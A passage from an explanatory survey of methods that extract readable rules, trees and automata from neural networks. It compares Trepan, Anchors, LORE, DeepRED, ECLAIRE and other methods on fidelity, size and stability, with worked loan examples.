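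In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) followed a fraud detector through four successive periods. The mix of transactions changed, but the relationship between a transaction's features and fraud showed no detectable change. The explanations were feature scores, which Ozechi tested by replacing the five highest-scoring features with typical values and recording how much the detector's output moved. When the detector stayed fixed, this effect shrank by about 9% from the first period to the last. When the detector was retrained, replacing the features chosen by the old explanations had 25–30% less effect than replacing those chosen by new ones, and the gap did not widen over time.

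This is a single data set with no rules in it, and a weaker effect could also mean the detector had become less sensitive in general. Still, the larger loss came with retraining, which is easy to notice, and a lender that retrains its model can extract the rules again at the same time. Ozechi considers old explanations good enough as a secondary signal, but not where someone needs an accurate account of current decisions.

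### Different rules from the same network

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, "approve if A and B", "approve if A and C", "approve if B and C" and even "approve if A" each have a fidelity of 75%. An extraction method that can return only one short rule has no good basis for choosing among them, so chance differences in its sample may determine which reason the applicant is given.

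Decision trees are especially prone to this. The usual algorithm picks the best first question, divides the data by the answer and repeats the process in each part. If two questions are almost equally good, a slightly different sample can change which one is picked, and with it the rest of the tree below. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) extracted a tree 100 times from one fixed model, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees. At each split, the method estimates whether the same question would be chosen again on fresh data, and queries the model further if this is too uncertain. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the method could use up to a million queries per split. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million queries barely changed this, so measuring fidelity alone would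 not have revealed the instability.

The method also reduced an 88-question screening test for depression to a tree in which each person answers at most five questions. The tree agrees with the full model about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 generated cases per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs. A follow-up, *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), extends the approach to other kinds of surrogate model but concludes that the computation becomes infeasible for very complex ones.

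Some methods are designed to be stable. *SIRUS* (2019) presents an algorithm that learns rules from data and returns the same list whenever it runs on the same data. On one data set it produced six rules, while two equally accurate methods produced longer lists that changed from run to run.

Two different rules can also select nearly the same people. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) reports two rules for breast-cancer data that share two conditions and differ in the rest, yet the patients they select overlap by 98.7%. Both rules could be faithful, and a doctor who saw only one might give too much importance to the measurements it uses.

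Retraining a network can also change its explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks that perform about equally well and finds that their explanations can differ noticeably, most of all when training starts from different random weights. The usual quality criteria for extracted rules may not capture these differences. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define consistency by whether the rules' predictions stay the same when the network is retrained, so two rule sets with different conditions could count as consistent.

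### When high fidelity is enough

A surrogate is only an approximation, but a good one can still be useful for some purposes. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tree replaces the model and makes the decisions itself, people can reasonably treat it as the explanation, even if chance partly determined its structure. The depression questionnaire is such a case. The tree's accuracy then matters more than its fidelity to the old model.

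High fidelity is also enough to estimate overall rates. If the surrogate's decision differs from the network's for 2% of applicants, the two models' approval rates differ by at most two percentage points. However, Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate's estimate of the gap in approval rates between two groups is off by exactly the difference in its average error for them. An auditor should therefore check that the surrogate's average error is similar in both groups before using it to compare them.

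Surrogates are also convenient to query. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that answers detailed "what if" questions about a decision tree. They state that the answers apply to an underlying black-box model only if the tree is sufficiently faithful to it. They measure fidelity at each leaf of the tree, which is more informative than a single average. For the loan surrogate with all eight kinds equally common, the "approve" leaf has a fidelity of 100% and the "refuse" leaf only 67%. Every refused applicant is at the weaker leaf, and refused applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

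The reply fails for refused applicants, who want to know what would have changed the decision, because high overall fidelity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Burger offers no universal threshold for acceptable error, because it depends on the use and its consequences. But the lender can check an individual explanation directly. For the applicant with only B, three more queries, each changing one fact, would show that either a higher income or two years in the job would have been enough. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and far too many larger combinations to test, so queries alone cannot guarantee that a rule always holds.

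## Rules learned from a network's answers

Anyone who can run a network can collect its outputs for many inputs and fit a readable model to them. This is ordinary machine learning with the network's outputs in place of the true labels, and the code is short. A lender who wants a decision tree to describe its credit model would train the tree on the model's approvals and refusals and ignore who repaid. For example, State and colleagues use a trained network to label its own training data, then fit a decision tree to those labels.

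The network can also label inputs that nobody has collected, which helps because a decision tree runs out of data quickly. Each question splits the examples between two branches, so after four successive questions, 300 examples leave an average of about 19 per branch, which is often too few to choose a good next question. The algorithm can generate as many more inputs as each branch needs and use the network to label them.

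### How Trepan builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this idea in Trepan. The algorithm starts with a single leaf and the network's labels for the training examples, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the leaf to split. Each leaf's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf with 40% of inputs and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it goes ahead of a leaf with 5% of inputs and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025.
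2. Generate extra inputs that would reach this leaf, and have the network label them. Trepan draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the experiments it used at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, for each split.
3. Choose a question of the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?"
4. Check whether each new branch needs further questions.

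To choose a question, Trepan first finds the single condition with the highest gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's output divided by a measure of how finely the question splits the cases. It then adds conditions one at a time as long as the ratio improves, either keeping m, the number of conditions that must hold, the same or raising it by one.

The loan unit approves anyone who meets at least two of the conditions A, B and C. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the question "A?" has a gain ratio of 0.19. Adding B and raising m to 2 gives "both A and B?", with a ratio of 0.38. Adding C while keeping m at 2 gives "at least two of A, B and C?", with a ratio of 1, because it separates approvals from refusals perfectly. This one question replaces the five in an ordinary tree. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of conditions.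 Trepan can express "at least 10 of 20" as a single question, but it would take 184,756 if-then rules, one for each set of ten conditions.

Trepan turns a branch into a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all inputs there get the same output. In the experiments, the probability that the most common output's share was below 95% had to be less than 5%. By the 3/n rule for test samples, about 60 identical answers in a row would be enough. Each tree was also limited to 15 questions to keep it readable.

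Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four data sets and compared its trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Trepan questions | C4.5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
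| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for insurance costs, by contrast, did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A tree with flexible questions can apparently keep some of a network's extra accuracy.

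The promoter data also show that a tree can be almost as accurate as a network without being a very good description of it. The tree and the network disagreed on about 14% of cases, but their accuracies differed by only three points, so the tree must have been right in about 40% of the disagreements.

These results are three decades old, and the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units. The number of questions understates the trees' complexity, since the ten questions in the protein-coding tree contained 36 conditions. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for readability and did not test the trees on readers. Trepan draws each feature's value separately when it generates cases, so it could produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job and choose a question partly to fit that case. The fidelity figures avoid this problem because they come from real test cases.

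### Size and fidelity

Each extra level can double the number of leaves in an ordinary decision tree, and each leaf is a rule. State and colleagues measured the effect of the extra rules using Adult, a census data set of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their tool, REASONX, queries a surrogate tree, which here imitates XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. The figures may differ for a neural network.

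| Depth of surrogate tree | Maximum number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% |

Allowing four times as many rules removed only about a third of the disagreement. Fidelity levelled off in deeper trees, while the number of leaves kept growing exponentially.

Fidelity at a fixed depth varies much more between data sets. State and colleagues also fitted global and local trees of depth 3 to XGBoost models on four credit data sets. A global tree imitates the whole model, while a local tree imitates it around one person.

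| Data set | Share of larger class | Global tree fidelity | Local tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| South German Credit | 70% | 76.7% | 95.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93% | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 78% | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 56% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The highest global figure, 98.3%, is probably the least impressive, because 93% of borrowers in that data set have the same outcome and always giving the same answer might score nearly as high. The 76.7% for the German data may not be much better than a constant answer would score either. I expect the Australian figure to be the most informative, because the two classes are almost the same size.

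Interpreting the local figures takes even more care. State and colleagues generated the cases around each person by varying only the continuous features, and only three of the 20 features in the German data are continuous. The 95.2% therefore describes how well the tree follows the model when only those three features change. For 35% of the people tested, the local tree also gave no rule for reversing the decision. State and colleagues attribute this to generated cases that all lay on one side of the model's decision boundary.

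The trade-off between size and fidelity applies to trees of different depths built by the same method. A different method may do better with fewer rules, as AXSGC did against LogicXGNN.

### Why rules over pixels and words grow too large

A single pixel gives little information about what is in a photograph. If a dog moves slightly to the left, most of the pixel values around it change, so a rule about exact pixels needs a separate version for each position. Twenty positions across and twenty down make 400 versions, before any change in size, pose or lighting. Many visual patterns also depend on whether enough pixels in an area are dark, and a condition such as "at least 10 of these 20 pixels are dark" expands into a huge number of if-then rules.

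Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their effect depends on the words around them. For example, "not" makes a review negative before "good" and positive before "bad". A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the meaning of many sentences depends on more than two words. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) concludes that almost no readable rule-based system suits text or images, because they have too many features. Its method avoids this problem by explaining one decision at a time and treating an image as a few dozen patches instead of thousands of pixels.

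### Anchors: a rule for one decision

An anchor is a rule that is nearly sufficient for a particular output, meaning that when the rule's conditions hold, changes to the rest of the input rarely change the output. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor for a positive rating is that the review contains the words "not" and "bad".

Formally, a rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies A and

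P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ, for z drawn from D(· | A)

Here f is the network, D is a distribution of variations on x, and D(· | A) is D restricted to the variations that satisfy A. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. A precision of 95% means that 95% of the generated inputs that satisfy the rule get the same output as x.

How the method generates these inputs depends on the data:

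- For tables, it keeps the values that the rule fixes and copies the rest of the row from a randomly chosen real record.
- For text, it replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones.
- For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another picture.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the generated images are quite unrealistic. A user may learn little about how the rule applies to ordinary photographs from its 95% precision on such images.

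Precision is also an average, so a rule can pass the test and still be wrong for an identifiable group. Suppose 96% of the applicants in the lender's records have either no recent default or two years in the job. The rule "if income is above the threshold, approve" then has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor. But an applicant with an income above the threshold, a recent default and a new job satisfies the rule and is always refused.

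The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it estimates the precision of each candidate rule by querying the network. To save queries, it uses a bandit algorithm, which in each round samples more cases for the rule with the best estimate so far and for the other rule that could most plausibly overtake it. The search keeps the ten best rules at each length and extends them all. A rule passes when its precision reaches the threshold with 95% confidence, and the search returns the passing rule with the highest coverage. This guarantee is statistical, so an exact logical check may still find inputs that break the rule.

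Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on unseen records, using a neural network with two layers of 50 units.

| Data set | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| Reoffending | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Loan repayment | 96.7% | 16.6% |

The precision of these rules, called anchors, was close to the target, but the average anchor for reoffending applied to only about one person in 90. A user who wants to understand more of the model needs several anchors. For a model that combined 400 decision trees, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the test cases. Two anchors with different outputs can apply to the same person, though Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare.

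State and colleagues obtained somewhat lower precision in their 2026 tests. When they asked for 95% on an XGBoost model of the Adult data, the rules averaged 93.0%. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warns that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model too complex. It adds that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

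Anchors become long near a decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a 57% probability that a married blue-collar worker earned more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded features. The rule is correct but applies to hardly anyone else. A short anchor can reveal more, particularly when it is absurd. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what toenail was paired in a flowchart.

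### LORE: a rule and its alternatives

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) adds advice on how to change the outcome. Its method, LORE, uses a genetic algorithm to generate close variations on one input. The algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the most suitable. Half of the search looks for variations with the same output as the original and half for variations with the opposite output, so the method has examples on both sides of the decision boundary, which random variation may not provide.

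LORE then fits a decision tree to these neighbours. The original input's path through the tree becomes the explanation, and the paths to the opposite output that require the fewest changes become counterfactual rules. In an invented example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks to borrow 10,000. The explanation is that the model refuses people aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule is that the model approves smaller loans for people over 25, and another is that it approves loans for clerks who own a car.

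LORE's definition requires counterfactual rules to hold in the decision tree but doesn't require them to hold in the model, so an applicant could follow a rule and still be refused. To check a rule against the model, State and colleagues sample 10,000 points that satisfy it and count how often the model gives the output the rule predicts. Because they sample uniformly, the result may differ from the rate among real applicants.

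### Automata from networks that read sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. To describe such a network, Weiss and colleagues use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string.
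- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it does not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

L\* works out the automaton's states from the membership queries. It assigns two beginnings of a string to the same state if every continuation it has tried gives the same result after both. For example, the loan automaton approves once it has read two 1s. The beginnings 10 and 01 share a state because each needs one more 1, while 11 has a different state because it already has two. L\* proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far and revises it after each counterexample.

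Membership queries only require running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query by grouping the network's internal states into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one from L\*. When the two automata disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If the network contradicts the automaton from L\*, the string is a counterexample for L\*. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and they split a region. The method needs access to the network's internal states as well as its answers.

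It worked well on simple languages, recovering the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds from two-layer networks with 100 units per layer. For randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 runs. In another run, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, so passing the equivalence check doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network.

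Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise strings with correctly balanced brackets, and both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. After each counterexample, L\* could handle one more level of nesting, up to eight levels. The method then found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted. That network had fitted peculiarities of its training data instead of learning the general rule.

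The email network that accepted "25.net" also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Its behaviour was so irregular that after three minutes L\* had proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. A small automaton exists for the language the network was meant to learn, so the failure to find one was a useful sign that the network had not learned it.

Weiss and colleagues published a longer version of the study in 2024, which also shows the trade-off between an automaton's size and its fidelity. They extracted automata from networks that had learned a more complicated language badly, with an average accuracy of 74%. After 50 seconds of extraction, the automata averaged 116 states and agreed with the networks on about 85% of strings. After 1,000 seconds, they averaged 810 states, too many for a person to read as an explanation, and agreed on about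 90%.

### What an outside auditor can learn from queries

The main strength of learning from answers is that it works on almost any model. Trepan does not depend on a network's architecture or training, so it could also describe a model that is not a neural network. An auditor could use it on a system whose owner keeps the weights secret, if the owner allows enough queries. Guidotti and colleagues assume unlimited queries and consider this realistic in court or when a company tests its own product. An auditor who sees only past decisions has a much harder task, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed.

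The main weakness is that the answers give no direct information about untried inputs. Suppose a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs behaves differently when 20 of them take one particular combination of values. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching that combination, and a million random queries have a nearly 40% chance of missing it. The surrogate still gives an output for untried inputs, so a reader cannot tell which parts of the surrogate rest on evidence.

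Well-chosen queries help, but choosing the best ones may require information from inside the network. In the longer study, Weiss and colleagues also answered the equivalence queries by random sampling alone, which an outside auditor could do. This recovered all seven standard test languages. For the two bracket networks, however, random strings were rarely balanced, and sampling reached only two or three levels of nesting in 400 seconds. It found no string that either network wrongly accepted. For the email network, sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, whereas the search that used the network's internal states found "25.net" in less than five seconds.

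## Rules read from a network's weights and activations

Someone with access to a network's internals can use them to build rules as well as to choose queries. The weights determine how each unit combines its inputs, and the activations are the numbers that the units output for a given example. Early methods read rules directly from the weights, while several later ones fit rules to the activations.

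### The subset method

The loan unit approves an applicant when 2A + 2B + C is at least 3. The subset method looks for sets of inputs whose weights add up to the threshold, starting with the smallest sets:

- No single input is enough, because the weights are 2, 2 and 1.
- A and B give 4, A and C give 3, and B and C give 3, so every pair is enough.
- All three give 5, but this set adds nothing because it contains a pair that is already enough.

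This gives three rules, found without running the unit on any applicants: approve if A and B, if A and C, or if B and C. Each rule is sound because no weight is negative, so the remaining input cannot lower the sum. The rules also cover every approval, so they match the unit on any population.

Negative weights require a second search. The unit from Shi and colleagues, for example, outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. A alone reaches the threshold, but C lowers the sum to 0.10, so the rule must be "A and not C". In the same way, B gives "B and not C". A and B together give 2.10, and the sum is still 1.05 when C is 1, so "A and B" needs no exception.

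The computation needed rises quickly because a unit's n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Three inputs have 8 subsets, 20 have more than a million, and 228 have more than 10⁶⁸. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used a network with 228 inputs to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They had to limit how many subsets the search could return for each unit. It still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and these were much less accurate than the network. A faster search would not solve the whole problem, because the correct set of rules can be enormous, as with the 184,756 if-then rules for "at least 10 of 20".

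### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules from the subset method were variations on one "m of n" rule. Their alternative looks for such rules directly, in six steps:

1. Group the unit's inputs by weight, merging groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the sum reaches the threshold, or that never did so for a training example.
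4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights frozen, to repair any damage from the first three steps.
5. Write the unit as a rule that counts how many inputs in each group are on.
6. Simplify the rule so that it no longer needs weights, if this takes no more than five rules.

In one example, a unit has four inputs with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these sums, the small weights never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is "2 of 3", meaning that at least two of the three inputs with large weights must be on.

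In the loan unit, A and B form a group with weight 2, but C stays separate because its weight is 1. The method returns two rules, "A and B" and "C and either A or B", which together are equivalent to "2 of 3". With a wider grouping distance, all three inputs would share an average weight of 5/3. Any two would reach the threshold of 3, but one alone would not, so the method would return the single rule "2 of 3".

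Grouping also reduces the computation needed, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs per unit instead of exponentially. Towell and Shavlik had built their network for promoters from 14 textbook rules. The method extracted fewer rules than that, and they were about as accurate as the network on new examples.

The rules matched the network less consistently than their accuracy suggests. On a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a sequence, the rules gave the same answer as the network for 93% of the training examples. They agreed with it on 95% of the examples it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. On the promoter task, they reproduced only 10% of the network's mistakes. A biologist who wants good rules would welcome this, but an auditor looking for the network's mistakes would miss most of them by reading the rules.

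These networks were also unusually easy to read because Towell and Shavlik built them from textbook rules, so the hidden units (those between the inputs and the output) started with known meanings. The method assumes that training preserves these meanings and that every unit outputs nearly 0 or nearly 1. Most networks lack these advantages, though some researchers, such as Leandro (2026) in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, train the weights themselves to form logical formulas.

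### Chaining rules through layers

A rule about a hidden unit means little to an applicant, so the method has to replace each hidden unit with rules about the inputs. The lender's deeper network, which perversely refuses the best applicants, shows how this works. Its output unit approves if the original loan unit is on and the "all three" unit is off:

- The loan unit is on if A and B, if A and C, or if B and C.
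- The "all three" unit is off if not A, if not B, or if not C.

Combining each possibility in the first line with each in the second gives nine rules. Six are contradictions, such as "A and B and not A". The other three approve applicants who meet exactly two conditions, which is correct.

The number of rules soon becomes unmanageable. If each rule has three conditions, and each condition takes three rules to express in terms of the layer below, one substitution turns a single rule into 3³ = 27 rules with nine conditions each. A second substitution produces 27 × 3⁹ = 531,441 rules. Deleting contradictory and repeated rules reduces the total, but the program first has to generate and store them.

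### DeepRED: a tree for every condition

In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended an older method for one hidden layer to networks with several. DeepRED works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. One of its rules might be "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, answer yes".
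3. For each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", fit another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat until the conditions refer to the network's inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another, layer by layer, and delete contradictions and repetitions.

Each tree in DeepRED is a surrogate fitted to examples, not an analysis of the weights. The method therefore amounts to extraction from answers, one layer at a time, and its rules lack the guarantee that the subset method gives for the loan unit.

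The merging step often needed too much memory. About 46% of the 141 runs on five networks stopped early, mostly because they exceeded a 10-gigabyte limit. For a network with 784 inputs that classified images of handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of eight inputs, each 0 or 1. The network's answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. A decision tree fitted to the network's answers did no better than chance on new combinations of inputs, because no single input helps predict the answer. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible combinations.

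This was possible because the internal layers split the problem into smaller ones. With four inputs, a network can first compare the inputs within each pair and then compare the two results. Four well-chosen examples cover every combination within each pair, whereas a decision tree trained only on the inputs and answers needs all 16. The final rule set for eight inputs was still hard to read, with 128 rules of eight conditions each, the fewest possible for this function in if-then form.

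On another task, which an ordinary decision tree could express easily, DeepRED's rules were longer and less faithful than the tree fitted to the network's outputs.

### ECLAIRE: adding rules instead of multiplying them

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE:

1. Record the activations and the network's answer for each training example.
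2. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the answer from that layer's activations.
3. Take all the conditions of one such rule together, for example "unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6". Learn rules that predict directly from the inputs when the whole combination holds.
4. Give these input rules the answer of the rule they replace, and pool the rules from all layers. For a new input, the rules that apply vote on the answer.

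Suppose a layer yields one rule with two conditions and another with three, and each condition takes three rules to express in terms of the inputs. DeepRED replaces each condition separately, which gives 3² + 3³ = 36 rules. ECLAIRE replaces all of a rule's conditions together, so if each combination also takes three rules, it gives 3 + 3 = 6.

ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to d·N³·m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the number of units in the widest layer. DeepRED's running time grows exponentially with depth and with the size of the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the two on an easier XOR task, in which the inputs are ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and only the first two, rounded to 0 or 1, affect the answer. On average, an updated DeepRED took 391 seconds and produced 9,150 rules, while ECLAIRE took about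 4 seconds and produced 87.

The size of ECLAIRE's rule sets is also more predictable than that of DeepRED's. Across five rounds with different training data, DeepRED's rule count had a standard deviation of about 16,000, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. A small change in one of DeepRED's trees affects every rule set into which the program later substitutes that tree.

ECLAIRE's rules reveal less about how the network works. ECLAIRE pools rules from different layers and combines them by voting, but the network's layers operate in sequence, so the pooled rules do not follow the steps of the computation. They can still have high fidelity, but they are weak evidence of causal faithfulness.

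### xDNN(ASP): keeping the layers separate

Leaving the rules for each layer as they are also avoids the multiplication. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) fits trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but then writes the rules as a program in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which "not p" holds when the program cannot derive p. A solver takes the facts about one input and works out which statements follow, so it does the substitution for that input alone. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

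Their smallest example is a network with two yes-or-no inputs and six hidden units that computes XOR, answering 1 when exactly one input is 1. With rounded numbers, the program consists of six rules:

- Answer 0 if unit P is at most −0.37.
- Answer 1 if the program cannot derive that unit P is at most −0.37.
- Unit P is at most −0.37 if unit Q is at most 0.22.
- Unit P is at most −0.37 if unit Q is above 0.75.
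- Unit Q is at most 0.22 if both inputs are 0.
- Unit Q is above 0.75 if both inputs are 1.

The program shows the steps from the inputs to the answer, which ECLAIRE's pooled rules do not, and it uses only two of the six hidden units. But a reader needs the last two rules to understand what "unit Q is above 0.75" means, and a larger network may need many more such rules. Trieu and Son accept that the programs can be hard to inspect by eye.

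They tested the method on two artificial data sets. One is built the same way as ECLAIRE's XOR task, and in the other the answer depends on three of the ten numbers instead of two. Each range covers five network designs.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two numbers | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% |
| XOR of three numbers | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% |

The drop was one to three points on the easier task and eight to ten points when the task depended on one more number. Neither data set resembles loan files or medical records.

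These accuracy figures leave fidelity uncertain, because Trieu and Son define fidelity as the rules' accuracy relative to the network's and do not measure how often the two give the same answer. In the design with the most accurate network, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the rules 94%. If the rules repeated all the network's mistakes and added some of their own, the two would agree on 97.7% of inputs. If they never got the same input wrong, they would agree on only 90.3%. For the design with the best rules on the harder task, agreement could be anywhere from about 75% to 92%.

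The program can still be useful to an engineer. Trieu and Son counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules and found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. They then trained a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and it was just as accurate.

### Does access to internals improve fidelity?

Ciatto and colleagues expected methods that use a model's internals to be more precise than methods that only query it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide a direct test, because they also used the same tree-learning algorithm, C5.0, to fit an ordinary set of rules to each network's answers. The two breast cancer tasks use gene activity to predict a tumour's receptor status and tissue type.

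| Task | Answers only: fidelity | Rules | DeepRED: fidelity | Rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two numbers | 53.0% | 1 | 88.1% | 9,150 | 91.4% | 87 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0% | 22 | 92.3% | 4,141 | 94.7% | 48 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% | 13 | 89.3% | 599 | 89.4% | 30 |
| Gamma rays | 85.4% | 58 | 81.0% | 5,143 | 87.4% | 396 |
| Neutrinos | 94.1% | 151 | 86.4% | 263 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
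| Printed letters | 60.3% | 468 | 4.1% | 16,203 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

Using the network's internals made a large difference only on the artificial XOR task. On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE scored at most two points higher than the rules fitted only to the network's answers, and on the letters task it scored almost five points lower. It also needed between two and ten times as many rules. DeepRED never beat the answers-only rules outside XOR, and on the letters task it was close to guessing. The small differences are weak evidence, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data.

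Even the XOR result may overstate the benefit of reading a network's internals. Trieu and Son fitted a decision tree directly to data generated the same way and reached 84.4% accuracy, whereas C5.0 found no rules, possibly because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a setting that discards features that look unhelpful, and in XOR each feature looks unhelpful by itself. The answers-only method also used no generated examples, so Trepan, which can query the network as often as needed, might have done better.

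The network's internals helped to identify which features mattered. On the XOR task, ECLAIRE's rules seldom mentioned any of the eight irrelevant features, while a significant share of DeepRED's rules relied on them. So although DeepRED had full access to the activations and its rules matched the network on 88% of inputs, they often gave the wrong reasons for the network's outputs.

### How errors build up between layers

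DeepRED may lose some fidelity because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose a rule has five conditions on hidden units, and the rules for the layer below get each condition right for 98% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all five conditions are right for only about 90% of inputs. Fidelity need not fall that far, because the final answer may still match the network's when a condition is wrong. DeepRED could finish the larger tasks only with heavily simplified trees, so its results cannot show how much of the loss comes from accumulated errors.

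Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, removed this problem in order to see how well rules describe each layer by itself. They studied image classifiers and gave the rules for each layer the network's true activations from the layer before. For each unit, the program searched for the "m of n" rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

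where error is the share of inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the penalty for complexity. Complexity depends on how many conditions the rule would contain if someone wrote it out as if-then rules. The loan rule "2 of 3", for example, contains six.

Simple rules agreed with the final layer of three classifiers 98.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. The inner layers were much harder to describe with rules. In the layer just before the output, the digit classifiers often had no rule that was both simple and accurate, possibly because many individually unimportant inputs had a large effect together. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rules may never work as a general explanation of a network's internal logic.

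The pattern depended on how the network was trained. In another digit network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct images before the final layer learned to classify them. The third layer of this network was easier to describe with rules, but no rule, however complex, described the final layer accurately.

An accurate rule for the final layer is also only a partial explanation. It might show that the network outputs "7" when at least three of four hidden units are active, but not what in the image activates those units. Explaining that requires rules for the inner layers, where the method performed worst.

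An auditor who has a network's weights could in principle check an extracted rule against every possible input instead of a sample. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that this is co-NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to confirm, but no known algorithm can quickly prove for every network that none exists. The result applies to both ordinary if-then rules and "m of n" rules.

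### Rules for attention in language models

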